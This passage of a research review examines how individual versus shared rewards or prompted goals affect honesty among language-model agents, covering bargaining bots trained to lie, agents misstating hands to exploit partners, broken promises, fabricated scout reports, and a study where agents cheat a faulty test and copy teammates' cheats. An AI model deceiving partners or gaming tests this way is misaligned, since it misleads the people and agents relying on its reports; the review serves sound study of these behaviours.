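Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, resembles a difference reward. It builds sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no shortcut works in all of them. It then replays each game with and without the search for information and credits the search with the improvement. The value of a warning depends heavily on what the listener would have done without it. If both agents search, the average score is 0.55. If one does its own task instead, the score falls to 0.20 when its partner chooses wrongly but rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses right.

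With CREDIT, Muse looked, warned and succeeded every time under all three patterns. The method changes both the training games and how it assigns credit, so this result doesn't show how much the credit assignment contributed. The matched games alone might have been enough to rule out the shortcut. The agents also kept looking under the reversed pattern, though Muse's searches improved on the best alternative in only 7.3% of cases and Opus's in none.

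Smaller models still had trouble using what they learned. After training with CREDIT, OLMo-7B looked for the danger 99% of the time on the original pattern, but a correct warning led to a correct choice in only 64.8% of cases, and the team succeeded in 42.2% of games.

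## Language models trained on individual or shared rewards

The robots and small networks in most of the earlier experiments started with meaningless signals, whereas a language model starts with English and usually some training in honesty. Reward therefore doesn't have to create a code, but it can strengthen or weaken the model's existing habits. A listening model also already understands a sentence such as "I can't go below two dollars", so a lie can deceive it in the first round.

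Language models are not consistently honest to begin with. *When Agents Collude* (2026) tested them under pressure in simulated trading tasks. Before any further training, every model kept up deceptions more often in a multi-agent setting than on its own.

### Bargaining for one's own profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and these limits always allowed a deal. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they ran out of rounds, both got nothing. The gap between the two limits is the surplus, and the trade price determines how the agents divide it.

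In some games, only one agent knew both limits. Another language model read the transcripts and rated that agent's honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without lying. Five off-the-shelf models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so misleading claims were normal before any training on the game.

These claims gained the models little, because the agent that didn't know its partner's limit ended up with 58% to 70% of the surplus. It opened with an extreme offer, which was beyond that limit in about two thirds of games. The informed agent knew a deal was possible and tended to settle.

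The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its own share of the surplus as the reward. The learning rule was either group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and makes the better-than-average ones more likely, or a variant called CISPO. Training the buyer against a fixed seller lowered the price by 0.45 of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the rule. In the seller run with the larger increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money by trading.

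Honesty ratings fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although nothing in the reward favoured lying. They also fell with goods in three higher price ranges and when a second model did the rating.

It is less clear how much the agents' words changed. The rating model received the offers as well as the messages. In one example, the trained and untrained models sent nearly identical pleasantries, but the trained model's offers went past its partner's limit. Some of the fall in rated honesty may therefore reflect harder bargaining.

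Blocking the messages gives better evidence that they mattered. Without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage shrank from 0.217 of the surplus to 0.012. The trained seller kept its price advantage, but the share of games ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the buyer exploits the text while the seller relies on aggressive offers. But the drop in deals suggests that the seller's messages helped get those offers accepted.

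In joint training, one network played both roles and learned from the payoff of whichever role it was playing. The reward was still individual, since neither role gained from the other's profit. The network learned to lie but not to distrust, although training of this kind might be expected to teach both. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, while the buyer became slightly more trusting. Distrust may not have developed because an agent that goes along with a false claim at least gets a deal.

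Joint training didn't lead to an even split either. Prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed. In games where one side was better informed, the total payoff fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

The study didn't test shared rewards, but the rules of the game show what they might do. Suppose a bluff raises the seller's share of the surplus from 50% to 80% but sometimes ends the negotiation. With a sharing weight of 0, the bluff is worthwhile if it loses fewer than 37.5% of deals, and with a weight of 0.5, if it loses fewer than one deal in six. With a weight of 1, the seller gains nothing even from a bluff that always works, because the price only moves money between the two agents. Sharing therefore discourages bluffs by making lost deals matter more, but a partial weight would leave a bluff profitable if it rarely lost a deal.

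### Honest words and greedy actions

Individual reward doesn't always make language models less truthful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Neither can tell from its own hand who has won, so each sends one message before they both propose how many coins to take. The game then reveals the hands and proposals.

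The agents' combined score is highest, at 100 points per round, when they report their hands truthfully and give every coin to the winner. If both claim all ten coins and get five each, the total is 55.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when trained with GRPO on individual rewards. They reported their hands truthfully to each other but still claimed all the coins.

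This combination makes sense once both agents always claim everything. Neither has any use for the other's message, so lying would gain the sender nothing, and training does not penalize the habit of telling the truth. Small networks in this position would babble, but the language models kept making true statements that neither agent used. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, this is positive signalling without positive listening.

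The honesty disappeared when the listener did respond. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit its partner. It sometimes misstated whose hand had won and proposed a split in its own favour, which GPT-5 nano accepted. Like Blumenkamp and Prorok's frozen team, GPT-5 nano couldn't learn from being deceived. The researchers had the budget for only one run, so it isn't clear how reliably this happens.

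They also trained agents on the sum of both rewards and kept the rest of the learning method the same. Paired with each other, these agents earned the maximum. This required them to exchange usable information about their hands, so the shared reward must have made the messages effective. However, agents trained on individual rewards easily exploited the agents trained on the shared reward.

This study is the closest available comparison of individual and team reward in language models that talk to each other, but it doesn't measure honesty. The researchers describe the greedy agents as truthful with each other too. The type of reward seems to have mainly affected whether agents acted on what they heard. There doesn't yet seem to be a published experiment that changes only whether the reward is individual or shared and measures how truthful the models become.

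### Teaching agents to retaliate

Piche and colleagues' remedy for greed keeps the agents' rewards separate but changes how they learn. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Their method, Advantage Alignment, instead uses

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

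Here $A^1$ is the agent's own advantage and $A^2$ is its partner's, while $t$ is the current step and $k$ is an earlier one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strong the new term is, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts rewards that are further apart in time.

Suppose giving away coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 5 for its partner, and set both constants to 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is $-1 + 5 \times 2 = 9$, so training makes the generous action more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −11, and training makes it less likely. The sum of earlier advantages works like a sharing weight that rises when things have gone well for the agent and turns negative when they have gone badly.

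In six of eight runs, agents learned to claim nearly all the coins with the winning hand and almost none with the losing one. They also retaliated against greedy partners. In one example, an agent claimed all ten coins with a losing hand after its partner had done the same, then went back to giving them away once the partner did. New agents that were trained on individual rewards against the six successful ones learned to cooperate because exploitation no longer worked.

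The method responds to gains and losses, not to whether a statement was true, so it affects what agents say only indirectly. Cooperative agents need accurate reports to know who should get the coins. The game reveals every hand at the end of the round, so they could in principle retaliate against a lie, though the published example shows retaliation against a greedy claim. The researchers checked that the agents could cope with hands described in unfamiliar words, but did not report how the agents respond to false descriptions.

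### One score for joint work

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends GRPO to teams with a shared score. Each agent produces several responses to the same task, and the system combines the agents' responses into joint attempts. It scores each attempt, subtracts the average score, and trains every agent on the same result. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, both members of a pair get +0.3 for the last attempt, even if one contributed nothing useful to it.

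Despite this coarse credit, the method worked well for two agents. In one task, one small model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function that was supposed to use it. On problems suited to this division of labour, their combined programs passed 71.2% of tests after training, compared with 40.1% for an untrained pair.

The trained agents never sent each other messages. The one writing the main function had to guess what the helper function would do, and it sometimes added backup code in case the helper failed. Liu and colleagues also tested untrained pairs that could communicate. Pairs that had a round of discussion passed 41.9% of tests, barely more than pairs that worked separately. Pairs in which the second agent could read the first one's finished code passed 55.2%. Both forms of communication improved results less than training without communication did.

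The experiments don't measure honesty, and a team score can't guarantee it. In another task, two models wrote a short and a long summary of the same online post. Their joint reward depended on the summaries' lengths, how much their vocabulary overlapped, and whether they used linking words. It didn't depend on accuracy, so a pair could invent the contents of both summaries and still score highly.

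Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tried to stop language models from leaving the work to their teammates. Their agents answer a question one after another, and the last answer counts as the team's. Agent $i$'s reward is

$$R_i=-\ell_i+\frac{\rho}{n}C-P\,\mathbf 1[C<B]+\gamma_c\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

The first three terms come from a public goods game, in which people contribute individually to something that benefits everyone. They are a deduction for the agent's own effort, $\ell_i$, its share of the team's score $C$, and a penalty $P$ if that score falls below a threshold $B$. The constants $\rho$ and $\gamma_c$ set the size of the rewards, and $n$ is the number of agents. The last term, which is new, multiplies the team's score by the score of the agent's own answer, $c_i$.

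With $B = 0.5$, $C = 0.8$ and $\gamma_c = 1$, an agent that improves its own answer by 0.1 earns an extra 0.16, even if later agents ignore the answer. A difference reward would give it nothing in that case. The new term therefore encourages effort, but it doesn't depend on whether an agent's output helped anyone.

Liang and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, there is exactly one equilibrium of a certain kind, in which every agent contributes and the team reaches the threshold. The result is weaker than it sounds because they assume that any answer has at least some value, so every agent is bound to contribute something. The proof also requires $\rho/n$ to be larger than the cost of further improvement. Under that condition, the last agent would have an incentive to do its best even without the new term, because its own score is the team's score.

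The mechanism raised the accuracy of a team of three different models from 79% to 93% on a set of school mathematics problems when each model saw only the previous answer. Training appears to have adjusted a small controller that steers each model, not the model's own weights. Letting the models see all the earlier answers helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The study did not measure whether the agents represented their work truthfully.

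### Paying for information

A joint score gives no separate credit to a useful message in a long discussion. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CoSIR, a method that calculates how much each statement should help the listeners.

The training task uses a table of four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The best option has the highest total. Two to four agents each see part of the table, discuss it in ordinary English and then choose privately. A language model and a set of rules extract the ratings that agents report or ask for in each message.

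A separate program, the evaluator, keeps track of which ratings each agent has seen or heard. From these it calculates the probability that agent $i$ should give to the correct option, $P_i(y^*)$. The team's uncertainty about the right answer, which Chen and colleagues call team surprisal, is

$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2 P_i(y^*)$$

If three agents each give the correct option a probability of ¼, their total surprisal is 6 bits. If one of them reports a rating that raises this probability to ½ for the other two, the total falls to 4 bits, so the message is worth 2 bits. The program multiplies this value by 0.7, because listeners miss 30% of ordinary messages, and deducts 0.01 for each statement, which gives a reward of 1.39. A statement that repeats what everyone already knows gets a reward of −0.01.

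A false rating might also happen to push listeners towards the right answer. The program therefore checks whether each statement is true and whether the speaker had evidence for it:

| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| True, and the speaker saw it or heard it from a teammate | Its information value, or 0 if that is negative, minus 0.01 |
| False, but faithfully repeated from a teammate | −0.01 |
| True by luck, with no evidence | −0.01 or less |
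| Invented | −0.05, or less if it pushes listeners away from the right answer |

These rules come close to rewarding honesty, in the sense that a message matches what its sender has observed. A guess that turns out to be true earns nothing, and an agent that repeats someone else's mistake avoids the penalty for inventing one.

Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions. The program calculates how much a truthful answer would reduce the team's surprisal and immediately rewards the agent that asked, up to 2 bits. If an agent could answer a question but doesn't, it loses 0.10 on each of its turns. Most of the methods for individually rewarded agents don't penalise silence. Either an invented or a truthful answer ends the request, but an agent loses at least 0.05 for inventing an answer and at most 0.01 for answering truthfully.

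Agents receive a separate reward for listening. Before each of its turns and at the end of the discussion, an agent privately picks an option and adds up the ratings it knows. Its reward is the probability that the evaluator assigns to its choice, plus the fraction of the totals it calculated correctly. The agent gets credit for following the available evidence even if that evidence points to the wrong option, so the reward depends on whether the agent used what it had heard.

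CoSIR can get communication started where difference rewards can't, because the evaluator acts as a listener that already understands. A speaker earns credit for useful evidence even if its teammates ignore it. Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus, the reward is positive only if the evidence leads towards the right answer. But the program needs the right answer and a record of who has been told what, which are easy to provide for a small table and very hard for most real discussions.

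The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same games on the final team outcome alone. These are the average scores across the seven tasks, out of 100:

| Model | Before training | Team outcome only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
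| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Rewarding only the team outcome helped very little, which is good evidence that a shared reward can be too coarse to teach communication. However, outcome training gave the same credit to a whole discussion, while CoSIR compared 16 alternative messages at each point. Some of CoSIR's improvement may come from this finer comparison and not from measuring information.

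The trained agents also shared more information. In a task where each agent holds facts that the others lack, the Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of them, up from 68.5%, and Gemma's agents disclosed 15.3%, up from 9.9%. Another language model, used to look for failures in the conversations, found that agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%. The rate at which it found agents withholding information hardly changed, at 18.7% compared with 18.5%. Disclosure can rise while this rate stays flat, because the first measure counts specific facts and the second is based on a whole conversation.

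None of these measures counts false statements. The training penalises agents for making things up, but the tests on new tasks show only that agents share more, not whether they are more truthful. In one example, sharing helped correct an honest mistake. Four agents had to count how often a word appeared in lists divided among them, and one wrongly reported that its list contained none. After it posted the list, a teammate spotted the two occurrences and corrected the total.

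### A penalty for false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, also trained a speaker on what listeners come to believe, but in a conversation where the two sides want different things. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows a list of facts about the house, $\phi$, and a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about them before the conversation, $b_0$, and afterwards, $b_n$. The penalty depends on

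$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of things the seller said and the double bars add up the errors across all the facts. The researchers call this measure belief misalignment. It captures misleading hints as well as outright lies, because it looks at their effect on the buyer. In a comparison with human ratings of 60 conversations, it had a correlation of 0.79, higher than four other measures of deception.

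However, the measure lets truths offset lies. Suppose the buyer starts out undecided about three facts, with an error of 0.5 for each. The seller convinces the buyer of one falsehood and one truth and doesn't mention the third fact. The errors are now 1, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the same total as before, so the measure is zero. It would also be zero if the seller had said nothing. A seller under this penalty benefits from informing the buyer but isn't penalized for keeping quiet about a leaking roof.

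The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods. The table compares some of them with the original model and with its instruction-tuned version, which had gone through ordinary training to be a helpful assistant:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
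| Reinforcement learning for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The penalty cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means the buyer's beliefs moved neither closer to the truth nor further from it. In that case, the instruction-tuned seller would have left buyers about as badly informed as before, while the trained seller would have informed them well.

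Abdulhai and colleagues write that task performance did not suffer significantly, but the task reward fell by nearly a quarter, to 0.40. A model trained only for task reward, with a different algorithm, also ended up at 0.40, so part of the loss may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from training for honesty. Imitating filtered conversations achieved about half of the reduction in deception with almost no loss of task reward, so it may be the better choice when the seller still has to persuade people.

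The penalty works somewhat differently from sharing the buyer's reward. A seller with a team reward could still tell a lie that led the buyer to a better decision, but this penalty counts the false belief itself against the seller. The researchers trained their models only on the house task, with a buyer that was not told to be suspicious. They did not test whether the honesty would last against a buyer that learns to bargain in response.

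## Language models given common or conflicting goals

Researchers can also give a language model a goal in its prompt, such as keeping a settlement alive or ending up richer than everyone else, without changing its weights. Several recent experiments on honesty between agents do this. They take much less compute than training, but they test how honestly a model communicates when told to pursue a goal, rather than how it learns to communicate when rewarded.

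### Goals in a prompt and rewards in training

Training a model on a reward changes its weights, making it more likely to make false claims that earn reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining models on their own profits, and the models became less honest in this way.

Unlike a reward during training, a goal in a prompt does not change the model's weights, even when a lie succeeds. The model responds to the prompt according to its earlier training. Two agents told to keep a settlement alive share a stated goal, but nothing ensures that this goal overrides other habits from training, such as giving answers that sound complete. The model can still adapt during a game because its prompt usually includes a record of earlier rounds, but the adaptation ends with the game.

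Experiments that give language models a common goal in the prompt show how existing models behave, but not what the models would learn from training on a common reward.

### Scouts for a settlement

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, contains the most direct comparison of common and competing goals. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the same experiment in detail.

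Four copies of GPT-5.4 scouted four regions around a settlement that used one unit of food and one of water per round. If either ran out, everyone lost. Each agent saw only the region it was in. In each of the ten rounds, an agent wrote a private plan and could send one public and one private message. It then moved, gathered something, deposited supplies in the settlement or stayed where it was.

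In the first kind of group, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In the second, each agent's goal was to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups had two agents with the survival goal, one with the resource goal, and one whose goal was to visit every region. Fifty games of each kind gave 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent's turn in one round).

| | Common goal | Mixed goals | Competing goals |
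|---|---|---|---|
| Messages classed as deceptive | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Planned cases in which the agent sent no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

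Agents with a common goal had the highest rate of deceptive messages, sending nearly three times as many per agent-round as competing agents. This seems to contradict the view that shared interest keeps signals honest.

### What counted as deception

A program compared each report with a log of what the sender had seen. The program classed a report as a fabrication if the sender had never visited the region described, or hadn't seen the resources or events reported there. It also counted two rarer kinds of deception: denying that anything had happened and using vague words for large quantities.

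Under these rules, a true message can count as a fabrication. If one scout sees five units of gold in the mines and tells a second scout, who passes the news on, the second scout's message is a fabrication because that scout never saw the gold. Shi chose this rule, reasoning that the second scout presents hearsay as its own observation, but CoSIR's evaluator treats faithful repetition as honest. Agents with a common goal sent about twice as many messages as competitors, so they had more hearsay to pass on.

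The program can also misjudge reports that use the word "found". According to the thesis, it treats the word as a claim that new resources have just appeared. If a scout truthfully reported having "found" water at the river, but the water had been there from the start, the program would mark the scout as inventing a discovery.

Hearsay can't explain all the false reports, though. No agent has received a message when the first round begins, yet 15.3% of the common-goal agents' messages in that round were fabrications. In one example, an agent running on a smaller model with the survival goal was in a forest with one unit of food and no water, and reported three units of water. The fabrication rate in common-goal groups reached about 32% by the last round. Shi links the rise to dwindling supplies but acknowledges that other things also changed during the game. One of these is the amount of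 hearsay in circulation.

An appendix to the thesis gives different rates for what appear to be the same conditions: 32.4% for common goals, 22.4% for mixed goals and 17.5% for competing goals. The common-goal agents have the highest rate in both versions, but the order of the other two groups changes.

### Silence among competitors

Agents with competing goals mostly kept quiet. To identify planned deception, Shi had GPT-5.4, the same model that played the scouts, read each agent's private plan and judge whether the agent had intended the kind of deception that followed. An agent that planned to withhold something and then sent no message counted as having planned deception. The last rows of the table, combined, show that agents planned deception without sending a deceptive message in about 23% of agent-rounds under competing goals, 9% under mixed goals and 3% under a common goal. The unrelated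 robots that left their lamps dark at food withheld information in much the same way.

Planned and unplanned deception together account for about 25% of agent-rounds with a common goal, 22% with mixed goals and 31% with competing goals. The common-goal agents rank as the least honest only when the count is limited to messages.

The agents that started in the mines illustrate the difference. With the survival goal in a common-goal group, this agent sent 7.3 messages per game, of which 38.7% were deceptive. In mixed groups, the agent starting there was always the competitor, and it sent only 2.5 messages per game, of which 36.2% were deceptive. The competing goal greatly reduced how much the agent said but hardly changed how often its messages were false. (The second percentage rests on only 116 messages.)

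The prompts may have encouraged this silence. Every round, Shi asked the agents to consider what was "in your interest to share or keep private", and to include in their plans what they wouldn't share. Shi also told all agents, even those with the survival goal, that they would be ranked by personal gold if the settlement survived. The "fully aligned" groups were therefore given a common goal, but also a hint that their members were competing with each other.

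These results are consistent with the shared-interest view as a claim about motives, because the common-goal scouts seldom planned to mislead each other. A scout gained nothing by reporting water it had invented, so most such messages were false but not deceptive in the sense of benefiting the sender. Shi suggests that the model tends to produce plausible reports when it lacks direct observations, and that agents trying to inform the group have more chances to do so.

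The results count against the stronger claim that a common goal is enough to make messages reliable. Training on a common reward might help, but not if the reward were survival alone. Every settlement with a common goal survived, so accurate and inaccurate scouts would have earned the same reward.

### Promises that nobody made

Promises are easier to check than reports, because researchers only have to compare an agent's announcement with its action. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on six games with three to five players. They told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do.

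The models acted differently from what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to save everyone from a large loss. If two players have promised to volunteer, either can drop out and gain without hurting the group. In the public goods game, players put tokens into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them. With three players, withholding a promised token gains the player 0.5 and costs each of the others 0.5. A player with a sharing weight above 0.5 would keep that promise.

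The difference between the two rates suggests that the models gave some weight to other players, although the prompt told them to maximise their own payout. But the two rates come largely from different games. Every profitable deviation harms the group in the public goods game and none does in the volunteer's dilemma, so the models might have been responding to some other difference between the games.

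"Promise" is also a strong word for these announcements, because the researchers assigned them to the models and there was no other player to mislead. Most of the models' explanations didn't mention breaking a promise. The models may have treated the announcement as irrelevant to their payoff, which it is in a game with no later rounds.

In the thesis, Shi let models write their own announcements. Groups of five copies played each game for ten rounds, and every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in three of the six games:

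| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so all five players do best if they all make a full effort. The players' interests are nearly the same, and GPT and Claude broke fewer announcements in this game than in any other. Llama broke fewer only in a fishing game, where it broke 10.2% of them. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. GPT and Llama almost always broke their announcements in that game.

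This supports the shared-interest view more strongly than the scouts count against it. However, agents with a conflict of interest don't necessarily lie about it. The public goods game contains the same temptation as the diner's dilemma, and GPT ended up acting selfishly in both. In the diner's dilemma, it kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. In the public goods game, it acted against nearly all its announcements in the first round but at most a tenth of them by the ninth, when the payoffs show that it was contributing almost nothing. By then it was apparently announcing its selfish choices truthfully, much like the greedy but truthful agents that Piche and colleagues trained.

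### Lying to partners who can retaliate

Whether an agent benefits from lying depends partly on how its listeners can respond. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared a game in which agents could withdraw cooperation from a liar with one in which they couldn't. All the agents were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Some had instructions to deceive others for their own benefit, and some had instructions to avoid deceiving or exploiting anyone. Neutral agents were told only to maximise their own payoff.

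In the first game, pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds and could send each other one sentence per round. Each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, so an agent couldn't be sure whether its partner had defected on purpose. Messages helped honest agents recover from these accidents. After both had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without.

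The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while the neutral agents, whose goal was entirely selfish, broke only 1.1%. An individual goal in the prompt therefore did not make this model lie.

With messages allowed in this game, deceptive agents earned less than benevolent ones against all three types of partner. Deceptive agents averaged 1.69 points per round against neutral partners, 1.63 against benevolent ones and 1.45 against each other, while benevolent agents averaged 2.34, 1.90 and 1.68 against the same types. The benevolent agents' choices most resembled a strategy that answers defection with repeated defection. The researchers also used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread if higher earners left more copies, and the deceivers died out in that calculation.

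The second game was a simpler version of Cleanup, the orchard game that Radke and colleagues used. In every round, each of four agents chose either to clean or to harvest, and the harvesters divided the apples among themselves. Putting one deceptive agent into a group of three others gave these average payoffs per round:

| The other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each of the others | Group total |
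|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff and left everyone else with less. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more when messages were allowed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to retaliation. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with one liar, but agents in the orchard would lose their own apples if they stopped cleaning to punish a liar.

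The explanation is plausible, but the games also differ in the number of players, the payoffs and whether messages are public. A cleaner test would let the orchard agents exclude a liar from the harvest and change nothing else.

The group totals also show a limit of shared rewards. When agents could send messages, three benevolent agents and a deceiver earned 11.27 in total, while three benevolent agents and a neutral one earned only 8.67 because this second group cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. A reward based entirely on the team total would therefore have favoured the group with the deceiver. An agent that openly offered to harvest might have raised the total just as much, but the team reward would then have been the same for the honest agent as for the deceiver.

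The deceivers were instructed to deceive, so the study shows the effects of lying but not its causes. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes more directly, using a game in which agents compete for resources and can declare whom they will attack next. Agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. Explicit permission mostly increased bluffs and diversions and had less effect on direct betrayals.

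### Teammates and outsiders

Agents with a team goal might be honest with teammates while misleading everyone else. The party game Among Us seems well suited to testing this. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors know their own role and win by killing crewmates without being caught.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, with groups of different sizes and up to three impostors. Another language model classified what the agents said in meetings. Of the utterances it classified as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Deceptive talk had no reliable effect on who won.

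The rarity of falsehoods is limited evidence of honesty, because the agents seldom asserted anything and so had few chances to lie. About 98% of all utterances were suggestions or instructions, such as proposing that everyone check a particular room. Only 1.7% of the impostors' utterances and 0.5% of the crewmates' were statements of fact. The classification also seems to have had no category for honest speech, so some of the "evasive" talk may have been merely vague.

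Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain falsehoods but leaves ambiguity as a low-risk alternative. That explanation would fit a model trained to be truthful and then given a role that requires deception. However, the experiment tested only Llama 3.2, so the evasiveness might be specific to that model.

The experiment can't show whether agents are more honest with teammates, because they spoke only in public meetings. When an impostor gave an alibi, its fellow impostor heard the same words as the crew. A proper test would give each team a private channel and compare what an agent tells its teammates about an event with what it tells everyone.

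The settlement simulation did have private messages, and in common-goal groups every recipient was a teammate. Yet Shi's classification counted 40.3% of private messages in these groups as deceptive, compared with 24.9% of public ones. There were only 231 private messages, and some of those classified as deceptive may have been accurate hearsay, but there is no sign here that agents are more careful when addressing a single teammate.

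### One sentence in the instructions

Telling language models how their group is structured may change their behaviour, apart from any effect of the structure itself. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four language models played a game in which everyone earns the most if all four cooperate, but cooperating is worthless if even one does not. Before acting, each could broadcast a single word. When the models could see only their two neighbours' messages and knew about this restriction, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds, compared with every round when the same restriction applied but was not mentioned.

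El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation falls because players know that messages are hidden, not because they lose information. But the prompt that omitted the restriction also omitted the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, cooperation was 70% with the fuller prompt and 100% with the shorter one. Some of the effect may therefore be unrelated to hidden messages.

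Software can also create false effects. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked the transcripts behind an earlier release of their results. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently filled in fixed actions. This invalidated the strategic profile they had reported for one model, Kimi K2.

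*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest reason to be cautious about attributing an effect to teams. Language-model agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

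Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of four and sixteen, which shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round. The record was still empty then, so no agent could have copied a teammate. The higher rate might seem to show that belonging to a team makes agents less honest, perhaps because they share responsibility.

The team instructions, however, contained an extra sentence stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. This sentence accounted for the whole gap in cheating between team members and agents working alone. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team members did.

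Teammates influenced each other once they could read each other's work or messages. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Honest messages reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one teammate had pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two such warnings, 2 did. Models also differed a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

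The settlement simulation needs a similar check. Every group received the gold ranking and the suggestion to consider keeping information private, so these lines alone can't explain why competitors were quieter than agents with a common goal. But the competing goal may have made agents quieter only in combination with these lines. Running the same three sets of goals without them would show how much of the difference remains.
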